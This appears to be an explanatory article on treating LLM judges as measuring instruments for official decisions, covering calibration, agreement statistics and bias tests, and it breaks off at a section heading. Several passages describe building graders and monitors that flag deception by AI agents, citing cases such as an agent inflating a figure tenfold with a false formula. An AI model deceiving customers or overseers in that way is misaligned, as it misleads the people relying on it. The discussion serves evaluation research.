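# AI systems as measuring instruments for official evidence

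## How an AI output becomes an official reading

An AI grader is an AI system that assigns a score, label or verdict to an item, such as a student's essay, a biopsy slide, a batch of invoices or the transcript of another AI model's behavior. Each result is a reading. Many graders are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, and research papers usually call them "LLM judges". A reading becomes official evidence when an institution bases a decision on it without judging the item again.

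AI outputs become official readings in drug trials, where software scores liver biopsies and the scores help show whether a drug worked. The same happens with exam marks and audit findings, and with safety evaluations, in which one AI model reads another's transcripts and labels bad behavior. The practice is already routine among software teams. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a survey in which 92 percent of teams ran LLM judges in the automated checks their code passes before release.

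ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scores essays on five competencies, each worth 0 to 200 points in steps of 40, for a total out of 1,000. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models score 977 practice essays on that scale. Each model received the rubric and an essay and returned five numbers in a fixed format, which a small program, the parser, extracted. If a model returned a value that the scale does not allow, the parser changed it to the nearest allowed value, or to the lower one in a tie, so 100 became 80.

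Suppose a school adopted this arrangement with a pass mark of 600. The model returns 160, 120, 120, 100 and 100 for one student. These scores total 600, but the parser turns both 100s into 80s, so the school records 560 and the student fails without anyone at the school having read the essay. The choice of model could matter far more than the rounding. Sunkavalli found that two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores could differ by up to 219 points in how harshly they marked the same essays.

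### The vocabulary of measurement

Metrology, the science of measurement, has established terms for what happened between the essay and the failing grade. Two documents define most of them: the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), and the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (2008), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM).

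The measurand is the quantity someone intends to measure. How fully they must define it depends on the accuracy they need. In JCGM's example, a laboratory measuring a one-meter steel bar must state the temperature and pressure at which the length holds if it wants the length to the nearest micrometer, but not if the nearest millimeter is enough. Likewise, a school that only wants to sort a class into rough groups can use a looser definition of "writing ability" than a school that fails a student by 40 points.

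The instrument is everything that turns the item into a reading. For the essay, that includes the prompt and the parser as well as the model. OIML's vocabulary calls a reading an "indication" and distinguishes it from a measurement result, which is a value attributed to the measurand together with information about how far to trust it. JCGM treats a result as complete only when it includes a statement of its uncertainty. The school treated its 560, which was an indication, as a result.

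Error is the reading minus a reference value. For a thermometer the reference value comes from a better thermometer. For an AI grader it comes from a reference standard, meaning the best available judgment of the right answer, usually from a panel of human experts. Error has two parts, and a simple equation keeps them apart:

reading = reference value + *b* + *e*

Here *b* is systematic error, which stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement, and *e* is random error, which varies unpredictably. Averaging *k* repeated readings shrinks the typical size of *e* by a factor of √*k* but doesn't change *b*, which only a correction can remove. A grader's consistent tendency to score below the reference is called severity, and a consistent tendency to score above it is called leniency. Sunkavalli's data illustrate the difference between random and systematic error. One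 or two calls per essay were enough to make a model's scores highly reproducible, but on three of four sets of English essays, the models' scores were still further from a trained human's scores than a second trained human's were.

Calibration establishes how readings relate to reference values and then uses that relation to turn a new reading into a result. The correction can be as simple as adding a constant or multiplying by a factor. Measurement uncertainty describes the doubt that remains afterwards. OIML defines it as a number for the spread of values that could be attributed to the quantity being measured, while a newer introduction, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), describes it as the doubt about the true value that remains after measuring. JCGM points out that a systematic effect nobody has recognized adds to the error of a result but cannot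 be included in the stated uncertainty. A school could do the arithmetic properly and report its essay scores as accurate to within 15 points, even though such an effect had put them off by 100.

Much of what AI graders return is not measurement in the strict sense. An essay level resembles a patient's rating of pain from zero to five, which OIML's vocabulary classes as an ordinal quantity. The levels have an order, but the distances between them have no physical meaning, so adding five competency levels into one total is a convention. A label such as "fraudulent" is a nominal property, which has no magnitude, and under the vocabulary measurement "does not apply to nominal properties". According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the final draft of the vocabulary's fourth edition treats nominal properties at greater length, and the committee sent it to a six-month vote in January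 2026. The minutes also report that the committee's working group on uncertainty concluded from a workshop on AI that uncertainty matters in AI classification too.

### Counting right and wrong labels

For labels, a table of counts serves the same purpose as the error equation for scores. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built short answers to science questions so that each contained only some of the ten claims on a checklist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then gave a yes-or-no verdict on every claim. Because Zhu had put the claims in, the right verdicts were known without human marking. The counts here are calculated from the error rates Zhu reports, and the row totals are accurate to within about four.

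| | Grader answers "present" | Grader answers "absent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim present | 991 | 1 | 992 |
| Claim absent | 84 | 724 | 808 |
| Total | 1,075 | 725 | 1,800 |

Sensitivity is the share of true positives, by the reference standard, that the grader labels correctly (991 of 992, or 99.9 percent). Specificity is the share of true negatives that it labels correctly (724 of 808, or 89.6 percent). Overall agreement is 95.3 percent, but that figure does not show that nearly every mistake favors the student. It also does not carry over to sets with a different proportion of present claims. If the same grader assessed 1,000 claims of which only 100 were present, it would accept about 100 correctly and about 94 wrongly, so almost half of its "present" verdicts would be false.

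Reliability is the consistency of readings. Classical test theory, the older statistics of exams, expresses it as a ratio:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

The ratio depends on how much the graded items differ from one another, so it is a misleading measure of the grader's reliability and in large part describes the exam. Zhu computed a standard reliability coefficient (KR-20) and got 0.5223 from the model's verdicts and 0.5231 from the perfect verdicts. In simulations that held the grader's error rate fixed, the coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers varied more widely in quality.

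*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of validity from political science. Under this definition, people must first spell out the concept a measurement is supposed to assess, and the measurement is valid if they can then meaningfully interpret its scores in relation to that concept. A program that scored essays by counting words would be perfectly reliable but a poor measure of writing. Validity also depends on the use. In OIML's example, a laboratory with a sound procedure for measuring nitrogen in water may still have to validate it separately for nitrogen in human blood serum.

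### A thermometer and a grader

A thermocouple, the sensor in many industrial thermometers, turns temperature into a small voltage. The thermoelectric effect is well understood, so an engineer knows roughly how the voltage of a new thermocouple will vary with temperature before testing it. A laboratory then checks the thermometer against a more accurate one, which another laboratory has checked against one more accurate still, until the chain reaches the kelvin, the international unit of temperature. OIML calls this metrological traceability, which means that a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects the result to a reference, and each calibration adds some uncertainty.

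No comparable theory predicts how a language model's essay score will change with a longer paragraph or a reworded rubric, so people have to find out by experiment. JCGM accepts that the function linking inputs to result may come from experiment, so this is not disqualifying in itself, but an experiment covers only the conditions that somebody tried. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring instructions, the ranking of models from harshest to mildest held up well in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but much less well in English (0.56).

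Traceability is the harder problem, because a grader's chain usually ends in human judgment. The chain is very short for the Portuguese essays Sunkavalli used. Their human scores come from websites where evaluators correct practice essays, and the collection gives one set of scores per essay without recording who assigned them or how many people took part. Sunkavalli therefore used the human scores only to fix the zero point of the scale. The gap of 219 points between the harshest and mildest models is the same whichever reference is used, but a claim that a model is harsher than human examiners depends on the scores of people about whom nobody has any information.

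A reading does not have to trace back to a physical unit, because OIML accepts other kinds of reference. A Rockwell hardness number refers to an agreed test procedure, and laboratories report the hormone lutropin in units tied to a reference material supplied by the World Health Organization. A rubric, a trained panel and a rule for settling disagreements might serve as such a procedure, provided that a second panel, working separately, reached nearly the same scores. Some human panels seem capable of this. On the English essays, each scored by two independent trained raters, the two humans differed in severity by about 1 percent of the score range, while the models spread over 15 to 33 percent. Eleven models would tend to show a wider range than two people simply because the group is larger, but on a like-for-like measure of spread, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

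Zhu's constructed answers offer another solution, because the reference is the recipe used to construct each answer, not a human judgment. The method suits checklists of facts, but it is much harder to see how anyone would build an essay with a known amount of good argument in it. OIML adds that even a complete traceability chain does not guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose or that there are no mistakes.

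### Instrument or rater

Researchers test graders in two ways, depending on what they take a grader to be. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) treats a grader as an instrument with a response function, a rule that links inputs to outputs. It defines the instrument as the whole configuration, so changing the model version, the template that formats the conversation, the rubric, the settings that govern how the model picks words, the parser or the serving software makes a new instrument.

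Their title borrows a term from light sensors, which produce a faint signal even in darkness. The equivalent for a grader is to prefer one of two identical answers. On 102 tasks from a public test set, two models under two versions of the instructions never did so. When the same configurations had to pick the better of two different answers, the wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, chose the answer that the test set marks as better in 82 percent of tasks under neutral instructions and in 59 percent under strict ones. A grader that never prefers one of two identical answers can therefore still miss many differences in quality. A grader may also treat identical answers as equal for only some inputs. In an earlier trial, the model Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank ones.

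Sunkavalli's study takes the other view and treats the grader as a rater, one more examiner exercising judgment. A century of research on human examiners has shown how they go wrong. They differ in severity. They show halo, letting a general impression of an essay leak into sub-scores that ought to be separate. They also drift over time. A common statistical tool for separating these influences, the many-facet Rasch model, describes the chance that a rater awards level *k* and not the level below it:

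ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = quality of the essay − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − height of step *k*

*Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies Rasch methods to the rating of hate speech, warns that ordinary reporting combines the effects of examinee, items and rater into a single score. Estimating these effects separately requires several raters to score the same items. With such a design, Sunkavalli could show differences in severity that the usual statistics miss. All twelve models correlated with the human scores within a narrow range, 0.47 to 0.56, because correlation does not reflect severity. Adding a constant to every score, or subtracting one, leaves the correlation unchanged.

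Under the instrument view, a tester freezes every component and feeds in items with known properties, such as duplicates, blanks, and answers that differ by one fact. Under the rater view, a tester has people and several graders score the same material, then estimates how each one tends to score. The rater view also allows for disagreement in which nobody is mistaken, and Usami and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs of answers have more than one defensible rating. An institution that plans to rely on a grader needs both kinds of test, since a configuration can pass every check with duplicates and still mark 100 points too low.

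### One grader, the same mistake

The comparison with human raters breaks down over numbers. An exam board employs many examiners, and their faults differ. Suppose that examiners' severities vary with a standard deviation of 40 points. If four of them mark every essay independently, the harsh and the mild partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the panel's average severity falls to 20. Examiners who trained together share some habits, so the real gain is smaller. For *m* raters whose errors have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the average has standard deviation

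σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*)

If examiners' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging four examiners reduces the 40-point error to about 28 points. Averaging four calls to one model does not reduce its systematic error, because that error is the same in every call and so has a correlation of 1. Grading ten thousand essays instead of a hundred does not reduce it either.

A constant shared error doesn't change a ranking, although it can push a whole year's students below a fixed pass mark. An error that varies with some feature of the items distorts the ranking as well. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an invented example in which a student builds a tool that writes feedback, finds its style too long-winded, and compares the ordinary version with one instructed to write plainly. The LLM judge that scores both versions tends to give longer texts higher marks,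 with a correlation of 0.43 between score and length. It therefore penalizes the plain version for being shorter, and the student's improvement looks like a failure. A larger sample would only make the student more confident in the wrong answer. Shared errors also cluster on particular items. In Zhu's experiment, 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 wrong verdicts, so a student's chance of being misjudged depended partly on which questions came up.

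Using a panel of different models lets some of their errors cancel out. Sunkavalli's twelve models disagreed widely about severity, and averaging them would even out some of that disagreement. It would not remove preferences that most models share. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), a study of AI-graded investment memos, lists several that earlier research has documented, including a liking for length and confident phrasing. It concludes that using an untested judge in place of an outcome not yet available replaces a known source of noise with an unknown bias. That is usually a bad trade for official evidence, because institutions have long handled noise with second markers and appeals, but an appeal to the same model will tend to meet the same bias.

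Deciding whether a reading deserves official standing starts with defining the measurand and building a human reference. The next steps are to test the grader, correct its readings and check that they predict the outcome that matters. It makes sense to seek acceptance from a regulator, an exam board or a court only after these steps, and somebody then has to keep watching for changes in the grader. The same sequence applies to the graders that AI developers use in alignment evaluations.

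## Defining the quantity and building the human reference

### From a concept to a score

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that buys office supplies for customers, and it wants an AI grader to read the transcripts and flag deception. "Deception" can mean an outright lie, a half-truth, an omission or a bluff in a game. The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier call such a collection of meanings a background concept, the first of four levels in their framework. Chehbouni and colleagues adopt this framework for AI graders. The company has to narrow the background concept to one explicit definition, the systematized concept. It then chooses indicators, the measures it applies to each transcript to produce the score.

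Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, work through the example of measuring how much demeaning text an AI system produces. They first pick the social groups to cover, such as women or people over 40. They then use research in linguistics and psychology to list patterns that mark a text as demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The indicators are counts of each pattern, and the score is their sum. They ask who or what should do the counting only after defining the score.

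Separating the definition from the counting lets policymakers, members of the groups concerned, and others who will never read a grader's prompt debate what the definition should include. It also makes faults easier to locate. If the list of patterns leaves out common slurs, the definition needs fixing, and a more accurate grader would not help. Chehbouni and colleagues add that the goal of the evaluation should determine its design, regardless of what the grader does well.

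### A context of use for a deception grader

A context of use is a written statement of the purpose, materials and conditions for which people may rely on a reading. The sample below, for the purchasing agent, covers the main questions that Chehbouni and colleagues ask about context and criteria. It uses three forms of deception from *DECOR* (2026), a study that audits language models for deception: falsification (inventing facts or misattributing data), concealment (leaving out material risks) and equivocation (vague wording that masks a problem).

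| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To compare how often two versions of the agent deceive customers, before the company releases the newer one |
| Not for | Accusations about a single transcript; comparisons with other companies' agents |
| Materials | Complete English transcripts of purchases, including every message to the customer and every tool result |
| Definition | The agent deceives a customer if it gives a false or misleading picture of something that matters to the purchase although it had the correct information |
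| Indicators | (1) Does a message falsify, conceal or equivocate? (2) Did the correct information appear earlier in the transcript? |
| Labels | "Deceptive" if both answers are yes for the same message; "unclear" if a careful reader could defend either label; otherwise "not deceptive" |
| Exclusions | Slips in arithmetic; misleading text that the customer knowingly ordered |
| Reference standard | Two trained raters per transcript, working independently, and a third who settles disagreements |
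| Grader | One model version with a fixed prompt, settings and parser |
| Known gap | Lies that contradict nothing in the transcript |

Without such a statement, careful readers disagree and have no way to settle who is right. For *LH-Deception* (2025), a human expert spent three hours checking an AI auditor's verdicts on a 16-round interaction and disagreed with one of them. The agent had cited a source for an evaluation metric and then proposed a threshold that was not in the source. The auditor called this falsification, while the expert considered it a neutral suggestion. The auditor handled two easier cases as the expert would have, excusing a minor arithmetic error and flagging a figure that the agent had inflated tenfold and justified with a false formula. The sample's exclusion for slips depends on this distinction, so the raters' instructions would need examples of both kinds of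 error.

The result also depends on how deception is defined. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tests seven models on 720 software-development tasks each. For some of the tasks, its judge labels each response honest, deceptive, or "hallucination or capability failure", and the deception rate is the share of all responses labeled deceptive. If the only labels were honest and deceptive, the judge would have to count hallucinations as one or the other, and counting them as deceptive would raise the rate. Other tasks contain an openly deceptive request from the user, and the sample context of use would exclude those tasks.

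In a hypothetical set of 100 purchasing transcripts, the agent contradicts a tool result in 12, leaves out a risk it knew about in 6, makes an honest mistake in 9, and writes a misleading text that the customer ordered in 3. The deception rate is 12 percent if only contradictions of tool results count, 18 percent with omissions, 27 percent with honest mistakes too, and 30 percent with the ordered texts included. Under the two widest definitions, a new version that made fewer honest mistakes would seem more truthful even if it lied just as often.

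If the company leaves the definition to its raters, each will use their own. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) used 20 human annotators and lists their varying interpretations of deception as a limitation that may have added noise. More raters would average out some of that noise, but the average would combine their definitions into one that nobody chose.

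### Choosing raters and keeping them independent

The right raters depend on the measurand. For demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues consider sociolinguists, who are good at spotting linguistic patterns, members of the groups concerned, who know what it is like to receive such text, and crowdworkers, who are cheaper but may need more training. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research on posts from marginalized communities in which annotators familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who were not. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) points out that a panel of mixed experience represents the wider population of raters better than a panel of experts does. For the purchasing agent, finding the correct price in a tool result takes some expertise, but ordinary customers may be better at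 judging whether a vague sentence would mislead a customer.

Raters need written guidelines that define the concept and each indicator, with examples and counterexamples. A pilot then shows where the guidelines are ambiguous. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend piloting on a random sample and on cases chosen because they are hard. The final reference set should contain new transcripts, because the company will have adjusted its guidelines to fit the transcripts in the pilot.

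Blinding means hiding from raters any information that could sway them, above all the grader's label and each other's labels. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, one expert labeled 320 responses. A second expert labeled 100 of these without seeing the first expert's labels or the LLM judge's. Having the second expert label only a sample reduces the work needed to estimate agreement, but the other 220 labels depend on one person's judgment. The company should also hide which version of the agent produced a transcript, since raters may expect the newer one to be better.

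Medicine has long worked this way, for example with panels that read liver biopsies for drug trials. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016), four senior pathologists independently reassessed 50 breast cancer biopsies without knowing the original diagnosis. Their agreement ranged from 96 percent on the estrogen receptor group to 10 percent on a rate of cell proliferation. The same experts can therefore supply a good reference for one quantity and a poor one for another. Agreement also varied by subject in *DECOR*, where two specialists in AI deception independently labeled 600 scenarios. Their agreement was very high in most domains (a kappa above 0.80, on a scale explained below) but only 0.554 for responses about education. The benchmark that supplied the scenarios had labels only from an LLM judge.

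When two raters disagree, someone has to adjudicate. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, at least two annotators marked each of 300 answers as correct or incorrect, a third joined where needed, and the majority decided. A third vote always settles a disagreement when there are only two possible labels, but with three, all three raters may differ, so the guidelines should include a rule for that case. The company should keep the original ratings and calculate agreement from those, because adjudicated labels no longer show where the raters differed.

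### Items without a single right answer

Two raters can disagree without either being wrong, as with the unsourced threshold in *LH-Deception*, but adjudication assumes that one of them was. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish forced choice, where the rater picks one option, from response-set elicitation, where the rater picks every option that seems reasonable. If 70 of 100 raters choose "not deceptive" for a transcript under forced choice, we can't tell whether none of those 70 or half of them would also have accepted "deceptive". Guerdan and colleagues prove that this information is lost even if raters never make a mistake, unless the options cover every combination, which for a yes-or-no question only requires adding "maybe".

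Losing information about how people rated can lead an institution to choose the wrong grader. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models on a public collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The available ratings merged "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume how often someone who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic". If they assumed this never happened, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human raters' decisions to allow or suppress a comment 61 percent of the time, and Mistral Small 6 percent. If they assumed it happened 30 percent of the time, Claude matched 55 percent of the decisions and Mistral 84 percent. Claude scored higher on agreement with the majority label in both cases, even though Mistral matched more of the human decisions under the second assumption.

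More ratings per item also help. In the same team's simulations, decisions to allow or suppress an item based on one person's rating differed from those of the whole population of raters for 30 percent of items. Going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of grader more than any other change they tried. Adding the "maybe" option improved it about as much while needing only one rating per item.

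How the company handles unclear items affects how good its grader looks. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of confidence and deception in language models, compared its AI monitor with the majority human label after removing the items people had labeled "unclear". On the rest, 94 percent of the responses the monitor flagged were deceptive by the human label, and it caught 89 percent of the deceptive responses. Those are good results for clear cases, but in ordinary use a monitor has to label unclear ones too. It would be better to keep "unclear" as a label in the reference, report how the grader handles those items, and send them to a person whenever a decision depends on them.

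### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label:

*p*ₒ = items with the same label / all items

Two raters who each label 90 percent of transcripts "not deceptive" at random will agree on 82 percent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

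Suppose two raters agree on 90 of 100 transcripts. In one case, each rater labels 10 transcripts deceptive, and both label the same 5. In another, each labels 50 deceptive, and both label the same 45.

| | Deception rare | Deception common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "deceptive" | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first rater does | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater does | 5 | 5 |
| Neither does | 85 | 45 |
| Percent agreement | 90 | 90 |
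| Chance agreement | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |

Statisticians call this the prevalence effect. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, test the first case with the labels swapped. They treat low kappas at high agreement as a paradox and recommend another measure, the B-statistic, which is 0.88 here. For a deception grader, the low kappa seems more useful, because the company cares about flagged transcripts, and when one rater flags a transcript, the other agrees only half the time. Reporting agreement separately for each label is clearest: 50 percent on "deceptive" and 94 percent on "not deceptive" in the first case, and 90 percent on both in the second.

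In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) tested a system that automatically decides whether a new version of a marketing chatbot is fit for release. Two people judged 60 of the chatbot's responses without seeing the automated verdicts. They agreed on 83.3 percent of the responses, but the kappa was only 0.359. The published figures imply that one person rejected 12 responses and the other 6, with only 4 in common, and that chance agreement was 74 percent. With so few cases the kappa is imprecise, and a standard approximation gives a 95 percent range from about 0 to 0.7. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. Maiorano deliberately drew 20 of the 60 from failed tests, and a sample with fewer failures could have produced a different kappa from the same two people.

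Kappa is not very informative when nearly every item gets the same label. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked whether steps of legal reasoning occurred in AI-written analyses. They agreed 97 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.14. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), also on legal texts, had the same problem with quality ratings that clustered at the top of a five-point scale. It reported Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to this problem and never fell below 0.93. But no coefficient can show whether raters would recognize a bad item if the set contains hardly any, so the remedy is to add more.

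For ordered labels, such as essay levels, a near miss should count for less than a wide one. Weighted kappa does this:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *o*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *e*ᵢⱼ)

Here *o*ᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first rater puts in level *i* and the second in level *j*, *e*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the penalty for that disagreement. Linear weights use the distance between the levels, and quadratic weights use its square, so a two-level disagreement is penalized four times as much as a one-level disagreement. An LLM judge in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) matched the experts' combined score exactly on only 66.7 percent of 135 items scored on a five-level scale. It was within one level on 98.5 percent, and its quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.84. These results are reassuring if the score feeds into an average, but less so if a pass mark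 lies between two levels, because a one-level error can then fail a student.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both rate every item. Krippendorff's alpha is the better choice when there are more raters, when different people rate different items, or when some ratings are missing. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it works for unordered labels, ordered levels and numbers. In simulations by Zapf and colleagues, alpha stayed within 1 percent of its true value after they deleted half the ratings at random. A common version of kappa for several raters, which must discard every incomplete item, was off by about 25 percent.

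An intraclass correlation suits numerical scores, such as marks out of 1,000. Its consistency form is the reliability ratio of classical test theory, with differences between items as the true variance. Its absolute-agreement form adds a term for differences between raters:

absolute agreement = *V*(items) / (*V*(items) + *V*(raters) + *V*(error))

*V* stands for variance, and *V*(raters) reflects differences in severity. Suppose the standard deviations are 120 points for essay quality, 40 for examiner severity and 50 for random error. Consistency is then 0.85 and absolute agreement is 0.78. In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019) advise calculating both, since a gap between them reveals systematic error. An exam with a fixed pass mark needs absolute agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 134 studies by Li, Li and colleagues, found that ordinary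 correlations were commonly used for continuous scores, although they don't detect differences in severity.

Many papers describe kappa in words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". As the worked example shows, the same percent agreement can give a kappa inside or outside that band, depending on how common deception is. Geijer and colleagues warn that kappas from different studies can be compared only in broad terms, and that no value guarantees usefulness in practice.

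### Agreeing as well as people do

People often argue that a grader is good enough once it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. *Lies We Can See* (2026), which labels deception in games where an AI agent plays an imposter, reports a kappa of 0.79 between people and 0.71 between people and its LLM judge. It concludes that the judge can stand in for human annotators at scale. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports corresponding kappas of 0.76 and 0.71 for violations of a rubric on undesirable AI behavior, and its reasoning is much the same.

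Agreement between trained human raters shows what is achievable under the current definition and guidelines. If two raters give the same label to 80 percent of transcripts, it makes no sense to require a grader to match either of them on 95 percent.

Two statistical tests apply this idea to decide whether a grader passes. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) sets aside each human annotator in turn and checks whether the grader matches the remaining annotators about as well as that person does, with some allowance for the grader's lower cost. The grader passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators. This test needs the same people to rate every item, a requirement that *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes. It repeatedly draws items at random, takes three human ratings for each, swaps one of them for the grader's, and compares Krippendorff's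 alpha before and after. By default, the swap may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If people alone reach an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel must stay above 0.56, with enough certainty to rule out a lucky sample.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as graders on 20 datasets. With the standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95. The test also tracked accuracy well on a set of images with known labels. There, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. About 100 items were often enough, so a company or exam board could run the test on its own material.

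The informal comparison of two kappas is weaker, partly because the two often measure different kinds of agreement. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* compares its judges with labels combined from five experts, but compares the experts with each other in pairs. A combined label is less noisy than a single expert's. Suppose every rater is right 85 percent of the time on a two-label task and errs independently. Two raters then agree on 74.5 percent of items, while one rater agrees with the majority of five others on 83 percent. A grader no better than one expert would therefore appear to beat the experts by more than eight percentage points.

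The result can also depend on which person and which statistic someone picks. Maiorano's LLM judge agreed with the first evaluator on 80 percent of cases (a kappa of 0.444) and with the second on 73.3 percent (a kappa of 0.149). The two evaluators agreed with each other slightly more often than the judge agreed with the first, but their kappa was lower. The judge agreed with the second evaluator less than the first evaluator did on both measures.

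A system's agreement with people means little when the people hardly agree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* reports that the kappa for one label was 0.52 between judge and human and 0.54 between the two humans, and treats this as a sign that the distinction itself is hard to draw. That is probably right, but it is a reason to improve the definition before anyone relies on the label. Omar and colleagues found that a model answering at random could pass their test once human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2, which is still low for official evidence.

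Two pairs of raters can have the same kappa even when their disagreements affect the reported rate differently. In the second case of the worked example, two people each call 50 of 100 transcripts deceptive, and kappa is 0.80. A grader that flags the same 50 transcripts as one of those people, plus 10 more, agrees with that person on 90 of 100. Chance agreement is again 0.50, so kappa is again 0.80. But the grader reports a deception rate of 60 percent, while both people report 50, because the people's disagreements cancel out in the total and the grader's all go in one direction. Anyone who uses the comparison should therefore publish the full table of counts.

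Testing a grader is also harder when groups of people disagree. Omar and colleagues simulated raters from a larger and a smaller group with different views. Graders that followed the larger group passed at high rates, while those that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. If a label such as "offensive" matters most to a minority, the company should test the grader against each group's ratings separately.

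Comparing a grader with people cannot reveal mistakes they share. Suppose smooth wording leads both human raters and the grader to miss the same fifth of all lies, and they agree on everything else. Every kappa would then be 1, but the grader's real sensitivity would be 80 percent. Agreement among AI graders has the same limit. *Confidently Deceptive* reports a kappa of 0.80 between its two strongest independent model judges and states that this is not accuracy, because no true label exists for the responses.

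Some items in the reference set should therefore have answers that do not depend on anyone's judgment, like those Zhu built from a known list of claims. The company could write transcripts in which a tool returns one price and the agent tells the customer another, and mix them in with the real ones. Planted lies may be cruder than real ones, so catching them all would prove little. But if the raters and the grader both miss the smoothly worded lies, the company has found an error that no agreement statistic could have shown.

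## Testing the grader for bias and repeatability

A reference set shows how often a grader is wrong. To find out why, a tester changes one thing that should not affect the reading, keeps everything else fixed and counts the readings that change. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested each grader before and after introducing a single bias and reported the share of verdicts that stayed the same. In most published tests, the grader compares two answers and picks the better one or calls a tie.

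### Identical and empty inputs

In the simplest test, the tester puts the same answer in both positions. The only right verdict is a tie, so any preference counts as a failure and nobody has to label the answers. Usami and colleagues found no failures in their first two models, but passing on 102 pairs does not prove a failure rate of zero. A grader that failed 3 percent of the time would still pass all 102 pairs about once in 22 attempts. The audit's upper limit on the failure rate was 2.9 percent, with 95 percent confidence, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept a limit below 5 percent. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, failed on 2 of the same 102 pairs under neutral instructions. Its observed failure rate was only 2 percent, but it did not pass because the upper limit was 6 percent. A tester who is willing to accept occasional failures therefore needs more than 100 pairs to show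 that the rate is below 5 percent.

Blank inputs need a separate count. Llama-3.1-8B handled ordinary duplicates perfectly but always picked a winner between blank answers. Pooling the results would have given it a failure rate of 67 percent, which is wrong for both kinds of input. The sensible fix is for the software to reject blank answers before they reach the grader.

A grader that always called a tie would pass the duplicate test, so the tester also needs pairs with a known better answer. On such pairs, strict instructions to pick a winner only where one answer was materially better made Qwen2.5-32B miss the better answer much more often. Out of 204 comparisons, ties rose from 1 to 67, while wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. That change might suit a company that sends ties to a person, but not one that needs a decision every time. With Qwen3.6-35B, the strict instructions increased both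 ties and wrong choices.

A grader can also do well on average but poorly on one type of task. In a larger test of 485 tasks, another Qwen model chose the better answer in 80 percent of comparisons under strict instructions, enough to pass. On tasks that required following precise instructions, it chose the better answer in only 38 percent.

Finally, the parser has to read the output. Devstral Small 2 answered all 612 requests, but it wrapped 211 of its answers in formatting marks that the parser rejected. The limit for rejected answers was 1 percent, so the researchers reported no bias results for this model. The failure is little evidence of how well the model judges, but an institution using that configuration would have received no reading for about a third of its items.

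### Swapped order

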